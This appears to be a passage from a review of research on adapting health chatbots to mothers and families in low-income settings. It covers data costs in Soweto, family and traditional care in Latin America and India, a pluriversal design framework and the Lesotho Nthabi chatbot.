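The team analysed the transcripts with the framework method. They labelled passages by subject, starting with labels taken from the interview questions and adding new ones as they read. They then filled in a grid with a row for each group of women and a column for each theme, choosing quotations for each cell. The grid makes it easy to compare mothers with health workers, but it doesn't show how many women held a view. The researchers did not measure whether two people would label a passage the same way or ask participants to check the findings, because they thought both checks assume a single correct reading of an interview. Instead, colleagues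 questioned one another's interpretations.

The team identified four themes. Coping financially and emotionally as a parent took priority over any particular health worry. Clinics and other services were unreliable and explained too little. Technology had promise, but cost, access and crime limited it. Everyone wanted information, but the women found it hard to know what to trust and how to use it.

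### Data for one week of the month

One mother said she bought data at the end of the month and that it lasted a week. A mother in her position could use a WhatsApp chatbot around payday but not for the next three weeks, even if her baby fell ill. The researchers concluded that many mothers have data for only part of the month. A health worker said some people tell her they have no money for WhatsApp, which was one reason she preferred to visit them at home.

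Dietrich, Tsotetsi and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative study to explore strategies to improve the Road to Health Application*, interviewed 50 women in Soweto twice each, a month apart. The app is a digital version of the booklet South African mothers use to record a child's growth and vaccinations. All 50 women owned a smartphone and about nine in ten had finished secondary school, but most said they often went for long periods without data. Only 20 paid for all their own data. Partners paid for 14, parents paid for six, and ten relied on a combination. The developers had designed the app to work offline, but some new users found that it didn't. New users also downloaded the app over the study's Wi-Fi, so they avoided a data cost that mothers at home would have to pay.

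### What a month of advice would cost

Data prices and average incomes give a rough idea of how much a chatbot would add to this burden. South Africa's telecoms regulator, ICASA (2026), found that at the end of 2025 a standard prepaid 1GB bundle, valid for 30 days, cost R80 from MTN and R85 from Cell C, two of the four main networks. Asuer Connect, a small company that sells data over a bigger company's network, launched a 1GB bundle for R35 in January 2026. *Reconsidering Priorities for Digital Maternal and Child Health* (Coleman, Till et al., 2023) gives average monthly incomes of R2,500 in Soweto and R1,250 in Dikgale, a rural area in Limpopo province.

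The assumed message sizes are 5KB for a text, 0.15MB for a minute of voice and 5MB for a minute of compressed video. The other assumptions are that a woman uses the chatbot every day for 30 days and that 1GB is 1,000MB.

| Form of advice | Daily use | Data in a month | Cost at R80 per GB | Cost at R35 per GB | Share of R2,500, at R80 per GB | Share of R1,250, at R80 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
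| Text | 20 messages, counting both sides | 3MB | R0.24 | R0.11 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Voice notes | Five of one minute | 22.5MB | R1.80 | R0.79 | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Video | One of two minutes | 300MB | R24.00 | R10.50 | 0.96% | 1.92% |

Text costs almost nothing, and would still cost under R3 a month if messages were ten times as large. Video costs 13 times as much as voice. A team that wants to reach women who read little could therefore use voice notes and keep video for what people need to see, such as how to hold a baby while breastfeeding.

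But nobody can buy 24 cents' worth of data for the month. ICASA's *Bi-annual Tariff Analysis Report* of October 2025 lists Vodacom's new 30-day bundles as starting at R15 for 120MB. That is R125 per GB, so customers who can afford only the smallest bundle pay the highest rate. Vodacom's daily bundle is cheaper, at R1 for 30MB, but the customer has to use it that day.

The mother whose data lasted a week also uses her phone for everything else. If she had bought 1GB, she would need about 4.3GB to stay online all month. At the end of 2025, MTN and Telkom each charged R299 for 5.5GB, which is 12% of the average Soweto income. Asuer Connect's new 5GB bundle costs R105, or about 4%. A month of text advice would add less than a thousandth to the data she uses, but she couldn't receive it in the third week because she can't afford to be online then.

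WhatsApp-only bundles come closest to solving this. Telkom sells 1GB of WhatsApp data, valid for 31 days, for R30. That is enough for all three kinds of advice in the table, with plenty left for family messages. The bundle would cover videos that a chatbot sends inside WhatsApp, but opening links to a website would need ordinary data.

These are shares of average incomes, and the Soweto average may be out of date. For a household with no earner, even R30 may be too much.

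### Phones, skills and signal

One of the older relatives in Soweto said she was not "very savvy" with phones. Another described homes with no television or phone because nobody there had work. She suggested announcing a health talk in a hall so that those families could come and listen. Community health workers complained that the network might work one day and be down the next, and said that a lack of data or electricity sometimes kept them from reaching people.

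People who own smartphones can still be hard to reach. Wits University's *Mobile technology use in clinical research* summarises a study of 363 women aged 18 to 28 in the trial that Klingberg and colleagues recruited from. Staff telephoned them between August 2019 and January 2022 and failed to reach 174, or 48%. The analysis included only women with a single recorded call attempt, so some of them may simply have missed one call. The researchers' interviews with 20 participants are more informative. Most of the hard-to-reach women had their own smartphones, and they blamed poor coverage, technical faults, theft and the price of data and airtime.

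Eight of the 50 women in the Road to Health interviews said they changed phone numbers often, and users who switched SIM cards or phones had to enter their details in the app again. A chatbot that identifies users by phone number would not recognise a woman who had changed hers, and it might keep sending messages about her pregnancy to whoever has the old SIM card.

### Muggings and public Wi-Fi

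A community health worker told the interviewers that someone had mugged a member of staff and taken her tablet, and that the team had mostly left its tablets behind on home visits since then. This matters for chatbots built for health workers rather than patients, because workers may be afraid to take the device to the homes where they would use it.

Crime also makes it harder to avoid the price of data by using free Wi-Fi. Many parts of Soweto have public Wi-Fi, but people have to sit or stand near the hotspot to use it, and one mother said that she couldn't go and sit in the street to get a connection. Fear of theft therefore keeps some of the women paying for data when free Wi-Fi is a short walk away. Theft itself is expensive, since victims lose a handset and perhaps a phone number.

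Klingberg and colleagues report worries about theft and unsafe public places from all three groups of women, but they publish only one account of a robbery and one remark about Wi-Fi. They can't say how often phones are stolen or how many mothers avoid Wi-Fi hotspots. Workshop participants in Latin America raised other crimes, including extortion and people posing as health workers.

### What the women asked for instead

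The study takes its title from a mother who said workshops are useful because the people running them show you how to do things, and then asked, "Must you make an app?" She uses Facebook groups where parents help one another, but she still wanted someone to demonstrate things in person.

Others wanted tents in parks or schools, advertised by word of mouth, where anyone could come for advice. Mothers and relatives often proposed home visits from community health workers. These workers already operate across Soweto, but many of the women had never heard of them, so some of what they wanted already existed but needed better publicity. Interviewees also asked for food support, community gardens and help with childcare. One woman described her *stokvel*, a savings club whose members pay in each month and take turns receiving the money.

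The women also suggested digital services and support, including online clinic booking, vaccination reminders, food vouchers, more public Wi-Fi and free data for health purposes. One relative described queuing at a clinic and learning only at the front that it had no deworming medicine and no vaccine. She would have liked an SMS beforehand. The message would be free to receive and probably more useful to her than well-written information about worms. But the sender would need to know what the clinic had in stock, which a language model can't learn from its training text.

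In another case, a health worker knew a woman who was six months pregnant, had miscarried before and had not yet had an antenatal visit. Three clinics had turned her away, one because of renovations. A chatbot that urged her to book a visit soon would be giving correct but useless advice, because she had already tried three times. One mother asked what use it was to know something if she would gain nothing from it.

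The researchers were also cautious about the requests. Many women wanted more health education, but decades of research suggest that information alone seldom changes what people do. Taking participants seriously can therefore mean explaining why an idea may not work.

The interviews were the Soweto part of a larger project in four provinces. The project team used the findings to draw ten cards, each showing a problem such as misinformation or absent fathers, and took them to workshops in Soweto, Cape Town, rural Limpopo and Sweetwaters, a Zulu-speaking area in KwaZulu-Natal. About 40 people ranked the problems and then made models of possible solutions. People at all four sites complained about the price of data, but affordable health information ranked in the top two only in Cape Town and Sweetwaters. The Soweto and Limpopo groups both chose parents' emotional wellbeing and parenting skills.

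Their solutions relied heavily on shared places and equipment, including community radio in the rural areas, community-run wireless networks, and an "internet-in-a-box", which stores websites and videos so that nearby phones can open them offline. Only the Cape Town mothers are reported to have included a chatbot, along with group chats. They also set up a real WhatsApp group before going home.

The workshops are poor evidence that people want community wireless networks or that they would reject a chatbot. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that participants often chose the newest options or the ones that facilitators had spent longest explaining, and that every idea came from the cards. In another paper from the project, *Community-based Co-design across Geographic Locations and Cultures*, Till, Farao and colleagues (2022) write that chatbots were foreign to these communities and suggest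 that this may be why people did not explore them.

### MomConnect

In the Soweto interviews, the service closest to a chatbot was MomConnect, a government programme that registers pregnant women and sends them health information by phone. One community health worker said it was failing to connect or send messages and was "just kicking people out". Others thought it helpful but unreliable. Klingberg and colleagues note that these opinions are harsher than those in evaluations of the programme, and suggest that the women felt free to criticise because they didn't associate the interviewers with it. It's also possible that evaluators mostly hear from people for whom the service works.

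The women asked for a phone service that would answer their health questions, apparently unaware that MomConnect already offered one. The researchers cite a national evaluation which found that only about 8% of registered users had engaged with the features for requesting information. It isn't clear from the interviews why the figure is so low, and not using these features is a different problem from dropping out of a programme.

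MomConnect has since become much more like a chatbot. According to *What is MomConnect?*, from South Africa's National Department of Health, almost 5 million mothers have registered since 2014. They get free messages by SMS or WhatsApp until the child is two, and can ask questions through an automated chatbot or a helpdesk staffed by people. Reach Digital Health's *The Power of Dialogue* reports that the small helpdesk received more than 1,000 questions a day after the move to WhatsApp, so the organisation developed an AI tool to help answer them. The International Telecommunication Union's project page, *MomConnect*, lists content in 11 official languages and AI that sorts incoming questions by urgency.

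The move to WhatsApp made conversation easier but brought back the cost barrier. MomConnect has kept the SMS channel, so a mother without data still gets the regular messages, but she can't hold the same kind of conversation. These descriptions come from the programme's owner, its partners and organisations that promote it, and it is unclear from them whether the faults that the health worker described in 2021 still occur.

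### Prices, phones and free data since 2021

In August 2021, just after the interviews, MTN cut the price of its standard 1GB bundle from R99 to R85, matching Vodacom (McLeod, 2021, *MTN cuts data prices to match Vodacom's*). ITWeb later put the average across the four main networks at R83.50. At the end of 2025, MTN charged R80 and Cell C R85, so the big networks' headline price has barely moved since the 2021 cut. *Competition Commission Flags Fibre Price Hikes Despite Stable Mobile Data* (TechAfrica News, 2025) reports that all four networks cut their 1GB prices by more than 30% after an official inquiry in 2019, but that this relief had not kept pace with the rising cost of living.

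The larger change is that small sellers now charge R35 to R60 for 1GB. The main networks have mostly responded by making their bundles bigger. Vodacom replaced its 1GB bundle first with 1.2GB and then with 1.5GB at R95, which is better value per megabyte but doesn't help someone who has only R80. These figures may be slightly out of date, because Digital Street SA's *Telkom announces FY2027 mobile and fixed tariff updates* includes selected prepaid offers among the changes from April 2026.

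Regulation has moved slowly. In *ICASA regulation amendments a decisive step forward* (2026), the chair of Parliament's Portfolio Committee on Communications and Digital Technologies welcomed consumer rules that respond to complaints about prepaid bundles expiring. The rules take effect on 23 January 2027 but will not help a mother who uses up her bundle in a week. Fastest Fibre (2026), a price-comparison site, reported that ICASA withdrew its affordability inquiry on 30 September and promised a new version but gave no date.

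Free data is limited. Coleman and colleagues mention mental health websites that mothers can open without paying for data, if they have coverage and a suitable phone. In October 2025, ICASA published a draft rule that would require Telkom to provide free internet, including public Wi-Fi, at 171 government service centres. In March 2026, ICASA reported that it was still considering Telkom's response. Wi-Fi inside a staffed building would be safer than a hotspot in the street, but a mother would still have to carry her phone there.

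More people now have phones that could run a chatbot. Dietrich and colleagues cite an estimate of 44.5 million South Africans using mobile internet in 2021, with the number still rising in 2022. These figures include anyone who goes online, even people whose data lasts a week.

### What 28 interviews can establish

One mother's remark can reveal a problem with relying on Soweto's public Wi-Fi to make a chatbot free to use, but it can't show whether the problem affects 5% of mothers or 80%. Finding that out would take a survey of a random sample, and the word "many" in the researchers' summaries is no substitute for one.

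The sample included no men and probably leans towards women who are easier to reach, since they were already in a trial or working for it and could travel to the hospital. The family with no phone appears only in someone else's description. The interviews therefore probably make the access problems look milder than they are. The community health workers who recommended home visits make such visits for a living, but mothers and relatives asked for them too without having that interest, which gives the request more weight. A year of pandemic restrictions may also have made company and food support seem especially valuable.

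The requests for food and childcare are stronger evidence than they may seem, because the international funding call had already set the subject as digital health for mothers and children. A woman who answered by talking about vegetable gardens was departing from that subject.

The other South African studies support the findings on cost, but they are not all independent. The telephone study drew on the same trial, and the workshops grew out of these interviews and similar ones elsewhere. The Road to Health interviews, by a different research unit, are the best independent confirmation, though they also took place in Soweto. The workshops in the other three provinces are the best evidence that the price of data matters beyond Soweto.

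### Whether these barriers are cultural

The Soweto interviews are mostly evidence of material barriers, such as the price of data, a weak signal and the risk of robbery, rather than of cultural misalignment.

Culture played a smaller part in the interviews. When a partner pays for a woman's data, her access depends partly on what he thinks she needs it for. Some young mothers were unsure whether to trust their elders' remedies, and one older relative said that grandparents would welcome some teaching too. Language was a problem for users of the Road to Health app, which offered only English and isiZulu. One woman told Dietrich and colleagues that Tshivenda or Xitsonga speakers might refuse to continue the download when they saw this.

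The clearest cultural findings come from the rural workshops and concern how people talk to each other. *Hlonipha* is a custom of respect in Zulu, Sotho and other southern African cultures that governs, among other things, how women speak in front of men and elders. In Sweetwaters, the women did not fully discuss the card about recovery after birth until the man in the room gave permission. In Limpopo, a father politely asked the facilitators to skip him when the same card came round. The women in Soweto and Cape Town talked freely about their bodies. Till, Farao and colleagues treat this mainly as a difference between country and city, but no men attended either urban workshop, so the women there might have been just as guarded if men had been present.

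A private chat on a phone could let a woman describe her symptoms without other people listening. But she might still have to type certain terms for sexual organs that hlonipha bars women from using. One of the community health workers in Soweto thought that mothers should have pictures to help them explain what was wrong. A chatbot could offer pictures too, and drawings would use very little data.

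## Culture in health conversations: workshops and interviews in Latin America and India

Peters and colleagues ran eight workshops with 108 Latin Americans in May and June 2024 to find the points in a health conversation where a chatbot's assumptions might clash with its users' lives. They asked people to make up stories about drawings adapted from the South African project. The findings come from 97 participants because the analysis excluded the first workshop, a pilot in London.

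| Place | Date in 2024 | Group | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| London (pilot) | 17 May | Mixed | 11 |
| Cardiff | 20 May | Laypeople | 9 |
| Córdoba, Argentina | 28 May | Professionals | 20 |
| Carlos Paz, Argentina | 30 May | Laypeople | 21 |
| Lima, Peru | 10 June | Professionals | 21 |
| Huancayo, Peru | 12 June | Laypeople | 6 |
| Huancayo, Peru | 13 June | Professionals | 6 |
| Lima, Peru | 20 June | Laypeople | 14 |

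The participants in London and Cardiff were Latin American migrants. The professionals were health staff, such as doctors, psychologists and community health workers, and people who research or build AI. The team kept them apart from laypeople because patients and doctors may speak less frankly in front of each other. In Huancayo, a commercial city in the Andes, most of the people counted as professionals were medical students.

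Each workshop lasted five hours, including nearly two for coffee and lunch. Small groups received an uncaptioned line drawing of people interacting and described the health situation they saw in it. Telling a story about an invented person let participants draw on their own experience without revealing it. Over lunch, the researchers wrote a 200- to 300-word description of a character from each group's story and used it to set up a chatbot that played the character. The chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already a generation behind the best models in 2024. In the afternoon, the groups chatted with the chatbots and discussed the possible benefits and harms of health chatbots.

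Fernanda Espinoza, who led the workshops, transcribed only the parts in which groups presented their stories to everyone, so the analysis leaves out remarks that people made only at their tables. Dorian Peters translated the transcripts into English and labelled passages by subject, with comments from two colleagues. Peters began with 62 labels on 682 passages and ended with 107 labels in six categories: what starts, helps or hinders a health conversation; the patient's own characteristics; sources of information such as doctors, insurers and the press; family and culture; obstacles to care; and chatbots. The final count means little by itself, because another coder might have split or merged the labels differently.

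### Families that decide together

Family and culture was the category with the most themes. One layperson in Lima said that older people who go to the doctor alone don't get seen, and that staff ask them whether they have children. A chatbot that told a 75-year-old in that neighbourhood to go to the clinic tomorrow would send him on a wasted trip. It would do better to ask who could go with him, and offer a suggestion if nobody can.

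In Huancayo, laypeople explained that women often move in with their in-laws when they marry. The older generation in the household may see no point in giving birth at a health centre, since they gave birth at home and believe that women's bodies are made for it. Some husbands and in-laws don't let women go to the doctor at all, especially if the staff are men, so a woman who is advised to book an antenatal visit may not be able to make that decision herself.

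Peters and colleagues conclude that the patient and family often act as one unit, and that software designed for two-party conversations doesn't account for this. The drawings probably contributed to that conclusion because they showed groups of people interacting. A picture of someone alone in a kitchen might have prompted different stories. But the drawings could not have suggested the clinic that turns away unaccompanied old people, and there are similar accounts from other countries.

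In India, community health workers called ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists) visit families at home. In their preprint, Peters and colleagues retell a case from Jain's 2023 MIT Technology Review article, *How Indian Health-Care Workers Use WhatsApp to Save Pregnant Women*. An ASHA named Patil was looking after a pregnant woman whose family would not let her follow medical advice. Patil had photographed hundreds of articles in regional newspapers in which doctors corrected common health myths, and she began sending them. After ten messages the family gave way, and within 12 days the woman's haemoglobin had risen. Patil had to persuade the people who made the decision, and she did it using doctors in a newspaper they could recognise. Journalists are more likely to write up successes than failures, so the case doesn't show how often this works. A chatbot could send the same articles,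 but only if the family had agreed to hear from it.

*Unpacking Personal(?!) Health Informatics* (2025) reports on a survey of 87 people in India and interviews with 22 about wearables and health tracking. Although the devices are made for individuals, people valued them for caring for one another within the family as well as for monitoring themselves. Low health literacy, awkward design and mistrust held back their use.

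A large household does not guarantee support, though. In *Socio-technical challenges in accessing antenatal services during pregnancy complications in Ecuador*, Carlo, Cruz and colleagues (2025) held eight focus groups with 43 women who had complications in pregnancy and interviewed 33 health workers in August and September 2019. One woman had moved back in with her parents, and her mother slept beside her to keep checking on her. Another lived with her husband and mother-in-law, had stopped visiting her own relatives because she had to rest, and left the house only for appointments. A chatbot that assumed Ecuadorian women can count on a big family would be wrong about the second woman.

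Professionals in the Latin American workshops said that patients sometimes lie to doctors to keep things from their relatives, who are often present at the appointment. A chatbot that included the family by default could expose these patients, but one that spoke only to the patient would leave the mother-in-law's veto in place. Asking each user whom to include seems the least bad option, though it fails if someone else in the house reads the phone.

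### Healers and home remedies

A professional in Lima said that many people turn to a grandmother who knows medicinal herbs, or to someone who passes an egg over them when they "have a fright". In much of Latin America, fright (*susto*) is an illness in its own right, which people may blame for tiredness, poor sleep or loss of appetite. A common treatment is to move a whole egg over the body to draw the illness out. A mother who types that her child has had a fright may mean that the child has been eating poorly for weeks, but a chatbot that took her literally would tell her how to calm a startled child.

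To give good advice here, the chatbot needs to do more than know the word. It has no reason to argue about the egg, which is harmless, but some herbs interact with medicines, and the poor appetite might be due to anaemia or an infection. The chatbot would need to ask about the symptoms and the herbs without implying that the grandmother is foolish.

Bagalkot and colleagues reached a similar view through research with communities on pregnancy care in South India. As Peters and colleagues report, one lesson came up in all three discussions they reflect on: any digital service has to "work with the tension" between modern medicine and traditional pregnancy care, whether religious or customary. Ecuador's maternity policy does something similar. According to Carlo, Cruz and colleagues, its community level includes traditional midwives and indigenous healers alongside public health centres, and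 the tasks at that level include identifying women at risk of complications. A pregnancy chatbot for Ecuador that mentioned only doctors and nurses would leave out part of the official service.

None of the main themes from the 43 Ecuadorian women concerned healers or religion. This may be because the researchers recruited women through hospitals and health centres, required at least one antenatal appointment, and asked mostly about dealings with antenatal services. A woman who relied on a midwife at home, or whose in-laws kept her away from the clinic, could not have taken part.

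### Stigma and fear of the clinic

One group of laypeople in Huancayo told a story about a young woman with HIV. Her family was modern but still reacted with prejudice when they heard the word "HIV". She feared that her baby would be born with the virus, which to her meant she could never fully become a woman. Employers might refuse to hire her, which would leave her more dependent on the family that had rejected her.

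A chatbot could help her greatly by telling her that treatment during pregnancy makes it unlikely that the baby will be infected. The usual next suggestion, to confide in someone close to her, could leave her homeless. Whether it is good advice depends on how her relatives would react, and only she can judge that.

Other invented characters avoided clinics for less dramatic reasons. Jesús expected the staff to look down on him because he had no money. José did not know that people can see a doctor when nothing hurts, or that he would have to queue, make an appointment and bring certain documents. A chatbot could help someone like José without much cultural subtlety, provided it had the right list of documents for his clinic.

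### Language and food

Everyone in the workshops had to speak Spanish, although Peru has 48 Indigenous languages. Research in the Ecuadorian highlands gives an idea of whom this rule excluded. For *Healthcare Infrastructures in Ecuador*, Carlo, Carpio and colleagues (2020) surveyed 400 adults as they left nutrition appointments at two public hospitals in Riobamba. Of those surveyed, 35% spoke Quechua as their mother tongue and Spanish as a second language, and 28% could not read or write. Of 48 health staff, 46 did not speak Quechua. Appointments lasted 20 minutes at most, and patients went home with a written list of foods without pictures.

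The survey also found that men were more likely than women to understand what the staff had prescribed, with an odds ratio of 1.72, even after the researchers adjusted for education. If half of the women understood, for example, about 63% of the men would have. The women attributed the difference mainly to childcare, rather than to language or beliefs. In 80% of cases they had come with children under five, and they were watching them while the doctor talked. Looking after small children is both a gender custom and a practical burden. In either case, a chatbot that repeated the instructions that evening, by voice and in Quechua, could help a great deal.

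The 2020 study did not test a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether one would work in Riobamba. Carlo and colleagues described problems in hospitals and a remote health post, then suggested phones as an opportunity, provided rural areas had a signal. Peters and colleagues cite the study as support for the idea that chatbots on mobile phones are viable in Ecuador, at least for some people.

Diets vary widely even among Spanish-speaking countries, so a professional in Córdoba warned that a chatbot's dietary advice can't be applied broadly. Argentines eat a lot of pasta, pizza and beef, while people in rural and Indigenous communities in Peru often depend on what is available nearby. One Córdoba group imagined an assistant for people with coeliac disease, who must avoid the gluten in wheat, barley and rye. It would list shops and restaurants with suitable food, show prices, suggest recipes and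 pass on news of food donations. It would be more useful in Córdoba than in an Andean village, because avoiding gluten is harder on a diet of pasta and pizza than on one of potatoes, maize and quinoa, which contain no gluten.

### Money, missing equipment and crime

Money was the most prominent obstacle to care in the workshops. Participants' characters couldn't afford medicine, treatment, the journey or a day off work. Distance came next, followed by pharmacies without supplies and clinics without doctors or available appointments.

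The pregnant women in Ecuador described similar problems. One spent almost a week phoning for an appointment. Another said her public health centre had no ultrasound machine, and a third learned only from a private scan that her baby had excess fluid on the brain, which the health centre had failed to diagnose. Carlo and colleagues group these problems as material, spatial, technical and organisational constraints, and add everyday ones such as childcare and work. Staff also complained about computer records that crashed when the power failed and about carrying legal risk with no emotional support. Very little of this is cultural, and the nearest thing to a culture clash in the study is between patients and institutions. One woman, for example, said that staff looked at her badly if she went back to ask another question.

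In Soweto, theft and unsafe Wi-Fi spots affected whether women could use a phone. The workshop stories were about crimes that would make a chatbot's advice wrong or dangerous. An Ecuadorian in Cardiff suggested that the people in one drawing might lack medicine because criminals had extorted money from the pharmacies and stolen their stock. Such a pharmacy is called *vacunada*, literally "vaccinated", because criminals in Ecuador call protection money a vaccine. A health chatbot that took the word literally could badly misunderstand the user.

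In an invented story from Lima, health workers were visiting neighbours on different days and at different times, and a warning went round the local WhatsApp group that criminals were posing as health workers. The story is evidence of what participants found believable, not of how often this crime happens. Peru does have volunteers who go from door to door, so a chatbot might reasonably tell a housebound patient to expect one, but it would then need to explain how to check who is at the door. A chatbot that asked for an address and offered to send somebody might itself look fraudulent.

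### Whom people believe

Peters and colleagues hope that a well-made chatbot could counter false health information, which was a worry in all their workshops. They draw on Karusala and Anderson's 2022 study of South India, *Towards conviviality in navigating health information on social media*, which traced misinformation to advertising, profit and politics. People there looked for health information to care for themselves and their families outside hospitals and clinics, and sharing it helped them rely less on formal care. But false information made them uncertain and turned health into something to sell.

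A purpose-built chatbot has no advertisers, so it could avoid some of these sources of error. But a language model can invent false statements, which worried the workshop participants. Correct information may also fail to settle an argument. Varanasi, Pal and Vashistha (2022), in *Accost, Accede, or Amplify*, interviewed people in rural and urban India about false claims on WhatsApp during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the villages, people of higher social status strongly influenced what marginalised people believed and how they responded. A young woman with correct information on her phone may still have to contradict a landowner or her father-in-law. The newspaper articles in Patil's case helped because they came with a doctor's name, and a chatbot would have to earn or borrow similar authority.

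### What participants said about the chatbot

Participants in Argentina were impressed that GPT-3.5 understood local slang, including *hincha de un club* (a football fan) and *chongueo* (casual sex). They noticed that its replies always ended by suggesting a doctor, but one professional in Córdoba found it too easy to get past its refusal to prescribe.

Neither of these main observations about the chatbot's performance involves family, belief or custom, and the article gives no example of the chatbot misjudging any of them. It identifies places where a chatbot could go wrong, which the researchers accordingly call sites of potential misalignment. The chatbot was also playing a character, such as one half of a couple expecting a baby, from a description the researchers had written in Spanish. That was a good way to get people talking, but participants were talking to something like a patient,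 when the question was how they would get on with an adviser.

Participants mostly wanted practical help from a health chatbot. Laypeople in Huancayo asked for guidance on where to go and which tests to have, delivered over WhatsApp because it needs little data. Professionals in Córdoba thought it could fill the long wait between appointments. Others wanted it to explain what the doctor had said, help people manage a long-term illness and adapt its advice to local shops and clinics. Participants expected empathy but didn't say what that would look like in software. Some professionals thought patients would be more honest with a computer, but the workshops could not test this.

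Participants were clearer about what a chatbot shouldn't do: diagnose or prescribe, pretend to be human, exploit people's data or promise more than it can do. The Chinese pregnancy chatbot that implied it had a baby would have broken the rule against pretending to be human. In Córdoba, one group discussed at length how easily a friendly manner could be used to sell people services. A professional in Huancayo did not want the chatbot to become a reason for nurses and technicians to stop talking to patients and their families.

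Clinic staff have an obvious interest in not being replaced, but other people shared their fear, and it has historical roots. Peters and colleagues compare chatbots with the Rockefeller Foundation's health campaigns in the 1920s and later programmes that offered poor countries a few selected services in place of full primary care. Critics say that such technical fixes overlooked the causes of illness and sometimes weakened local efforts to build public services. The Latin Americans' concern is compatible with South Indians' use of health information to avoid a trip to the clinic, since people can be glad to save a journey and still want the clinic to be there when they need it.

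Some of the requests conflict. Laypeople in Huancayo wanted the chatbot to say which tests would reveal a person's illness. That comes close to diagnosis, which professionals in Córdoba said a chatbot should not do. The groups never met, so they didn't have to resolve the conflict.

The remarks about slang and prescribing describe GPT-3.5, which few people would now choose for a new service because OpenAI's newer models are far more capable. The remarks about clinics, in-laws and extorted pharmacies are much less dated, since they describe people's circumstances. Participants formed all of these opinions after one day with a chatbot, and none of the workshops followed anyone who used one for a real illness.

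### The pluriversal framework

Peters and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist called the framework for "Pluriversal Conversational AI in Health". "Pluriversal" comes from design research, particularly the anthropologist Arturo Escobar's idea of designing for a world in which many worlds fit. The framework has three realms, drawn as nested circles. The inner circle is the individual, with themes such as emotional state, medical history and how much a person wants to know. The middle circle is relationships, including family structure, duties to relatives, friends and the workplace. The outer circle is ecosystems: health services, safety, traditions, climate and regional diseases, transport, and economic and political systems. Five further themes apply to all three realms, among them values and beliefs, and power and discrimination.

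Peters and colleagues started from the Taxonomy of Cultural Elements by Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, which language technology researchers use to classify aspects of culture. The taxonomy covers relationships, but mainly those between the two speakers. In Japan, for instance, a chatbot should know the user's age to choose the right polite forms. The taxonomy had no good place for people outside the conversation, such as a mother-in-law who never uses the phone but decides what happens next, so Peters and colleagues made relationships a separate realm.

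They illustrate the checklist with an imaginary WhatsApp chatbot for people in suburban Peru who care for a relative with dementia. Their example has no questions on relationships or safety, so the table below adds one on each, based on the workshop stories. It sorts the questions by the kind of misfit they would reveal.

| Realm | Theme | Question about the dementia chatbot | Kind of misfit | What a repair would need |
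|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Individual state | Should it ask who else is present before raising a delicate subject? | Cultural | Conversations with carers about what they can say in front of whom |
| Relationships | Responsibilities and reciprocity | Does it know that the daughter who gives the care may not be the one who pays or decides? | Cultural | A question to the user about who does what |
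| Ecosystems | History and traditions | Does it understand local ideas about ageing and the care of old people? | Cultural | Local carers to judge its answers |
| Ecosystems | Healthcare ecosystem | Does it know the local dementia services, and can carers get the medicine? | Material | Current lists from clinics and pharmacies |
| Ecosystems | Safety and security | If it mentions a home visit, can the carer check that the visitor is genuine? | Material | An agreement with the health service on identification |

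A design team could work through a table like this in an afternoon and would probably notice things it had missed. The framework does not rank its themes by importance or set a standard for how well a chatbot must do on each.

### What would not count as cultural misalignment

The framework covers traditions, roads, prices, government policy and the local mosquitoes. It leaves out faults that would be just as bad anywhere, such as giving ten times the right dose of paracetamol, inventing a clinical trial or losing the conversation when a server fails, but it includes nearly all others. A London chatbot that recommended a GP surgery with no free appointments for three weeks would be as misaligned as a Peruvian one that did not recognise *susto*.

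That is a coherent category, but it is usually called poor local fit. Calling it cultural misalignment makes the claim that chatbots are culturally misaligned very hard to refute, because almost any local failure will confirm it.

Peters and colleagues answer with the lesson they drew from the air filter, that users don't separate culture from the rest of their circumstances. They accept that a strict definition of culture is useful for many purposes, but they chose the word "pluriversal" because "culturally aware" was too narrow for what they had found. In the stories, dengue, jungle transport and the split between public and private hospitals shaped how people understood and talked about illness, as did religion and family. The clinic that turns away old people who come alone illustrates their view. Staff there act on a belief about what children owe their parents, but for the patient that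 belief is a practical barrier to care.

The breadth of the three realms suits designers who are looking for problems, because missing a problem is worse for them than misclassifying it. The realms are less useful for explaining why a chatbot failed. "History and traditions" is in the same outer circle as transport and funding, so a low score for ecosystems could mean that a chatbot lacks information about healers or about bus routes.

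The researchers doubt that any chatbot could learn all the cultures it will meet, because Peru alone has too many ways of life and individuals are often mixed and contradictory. They suggest that chatbots might borrow from psychotherapy and intercultural communication by assuming less about people and asking them more. This is attractive, and cheaper than collecting training data from every community in the Andes. But they did not test it, and models overlooked cultural cues in CCBENCH, which is a reason for caution. Asking the old man in Lima whether anyone can go with him to the clinic will help only if the chatbot uses his answer in its next message.

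## Health chatbots adapted with the people who use them

Adaptation often starts with a chatbot that already works somewhere else. One well-documented case is Gabby, an animated adviser brought from the United States to Lesotho, in southern Africa. American researchers designed Gabby to talk to African American women about their health before pregnancy. Gabby is a scripted chatbot that speaks aloud and gestures, and users reply by choosing from a menu. A randomised trial in the United States found that it significantly reduced risks to women's reproductive health.

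### From Gabby to Nthabi

*Adaptation of the Gabby conversational agent system* (Nkabane-Nkholongo, Mokgatle and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team adapted the health chatbot for Lesotho. In January 2020, a researcher from Northeastern University in Boston travelled there to meet eight health ministry managers, four district nurses and nine women aged 18 to 28. The team asked how Basotho (the people of Lesotho) use their hands and faces in conversation, which idioms they use, and what sort of character they would trust. Ministry officials chose the five topics: family planning, HIV, tuberculosis, healthy eating and folic acid, a vitamin that helps prevent birth defects. The team then based the advice on Lesotho's national guidelines.

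The chatbot Gabby became Nthabi, a young nurse in a Lesotho uniform with braided hair, calm gestures and a modest sense of humour. Because serial stories are popular in Lesotho, a local storyteller wrote one in 60 daily episodes, each ending on a cliffhanger. The chatbot also moved from desktop computers to phones, where the whole app downloads at once so that it works offline.

Nthabi uses Sesotho words and idioms but speaks English, because the team had no Sesotho speech synthesiser. Only English speakers could join the study, but most of them asked for a Sesotho version so that other people could use it. One participant said the character rolled her tongue so much that listeners needed headphones.

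The 33 women who tried Nthabi for three to four weeks otherwise liked it. One said she could listen with her parents in the room because Nthabi chose her words well. Nthabi's nurse's uniform made the information seem credible, yet the women preferred Nthabi to real nurses, who they said judged them. One gave the example of a pregnant 18-year-old who is lectured about how much she has been dating. This kind of treatment keeps young women away from clinics.

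### Too little memory, and the wrong food

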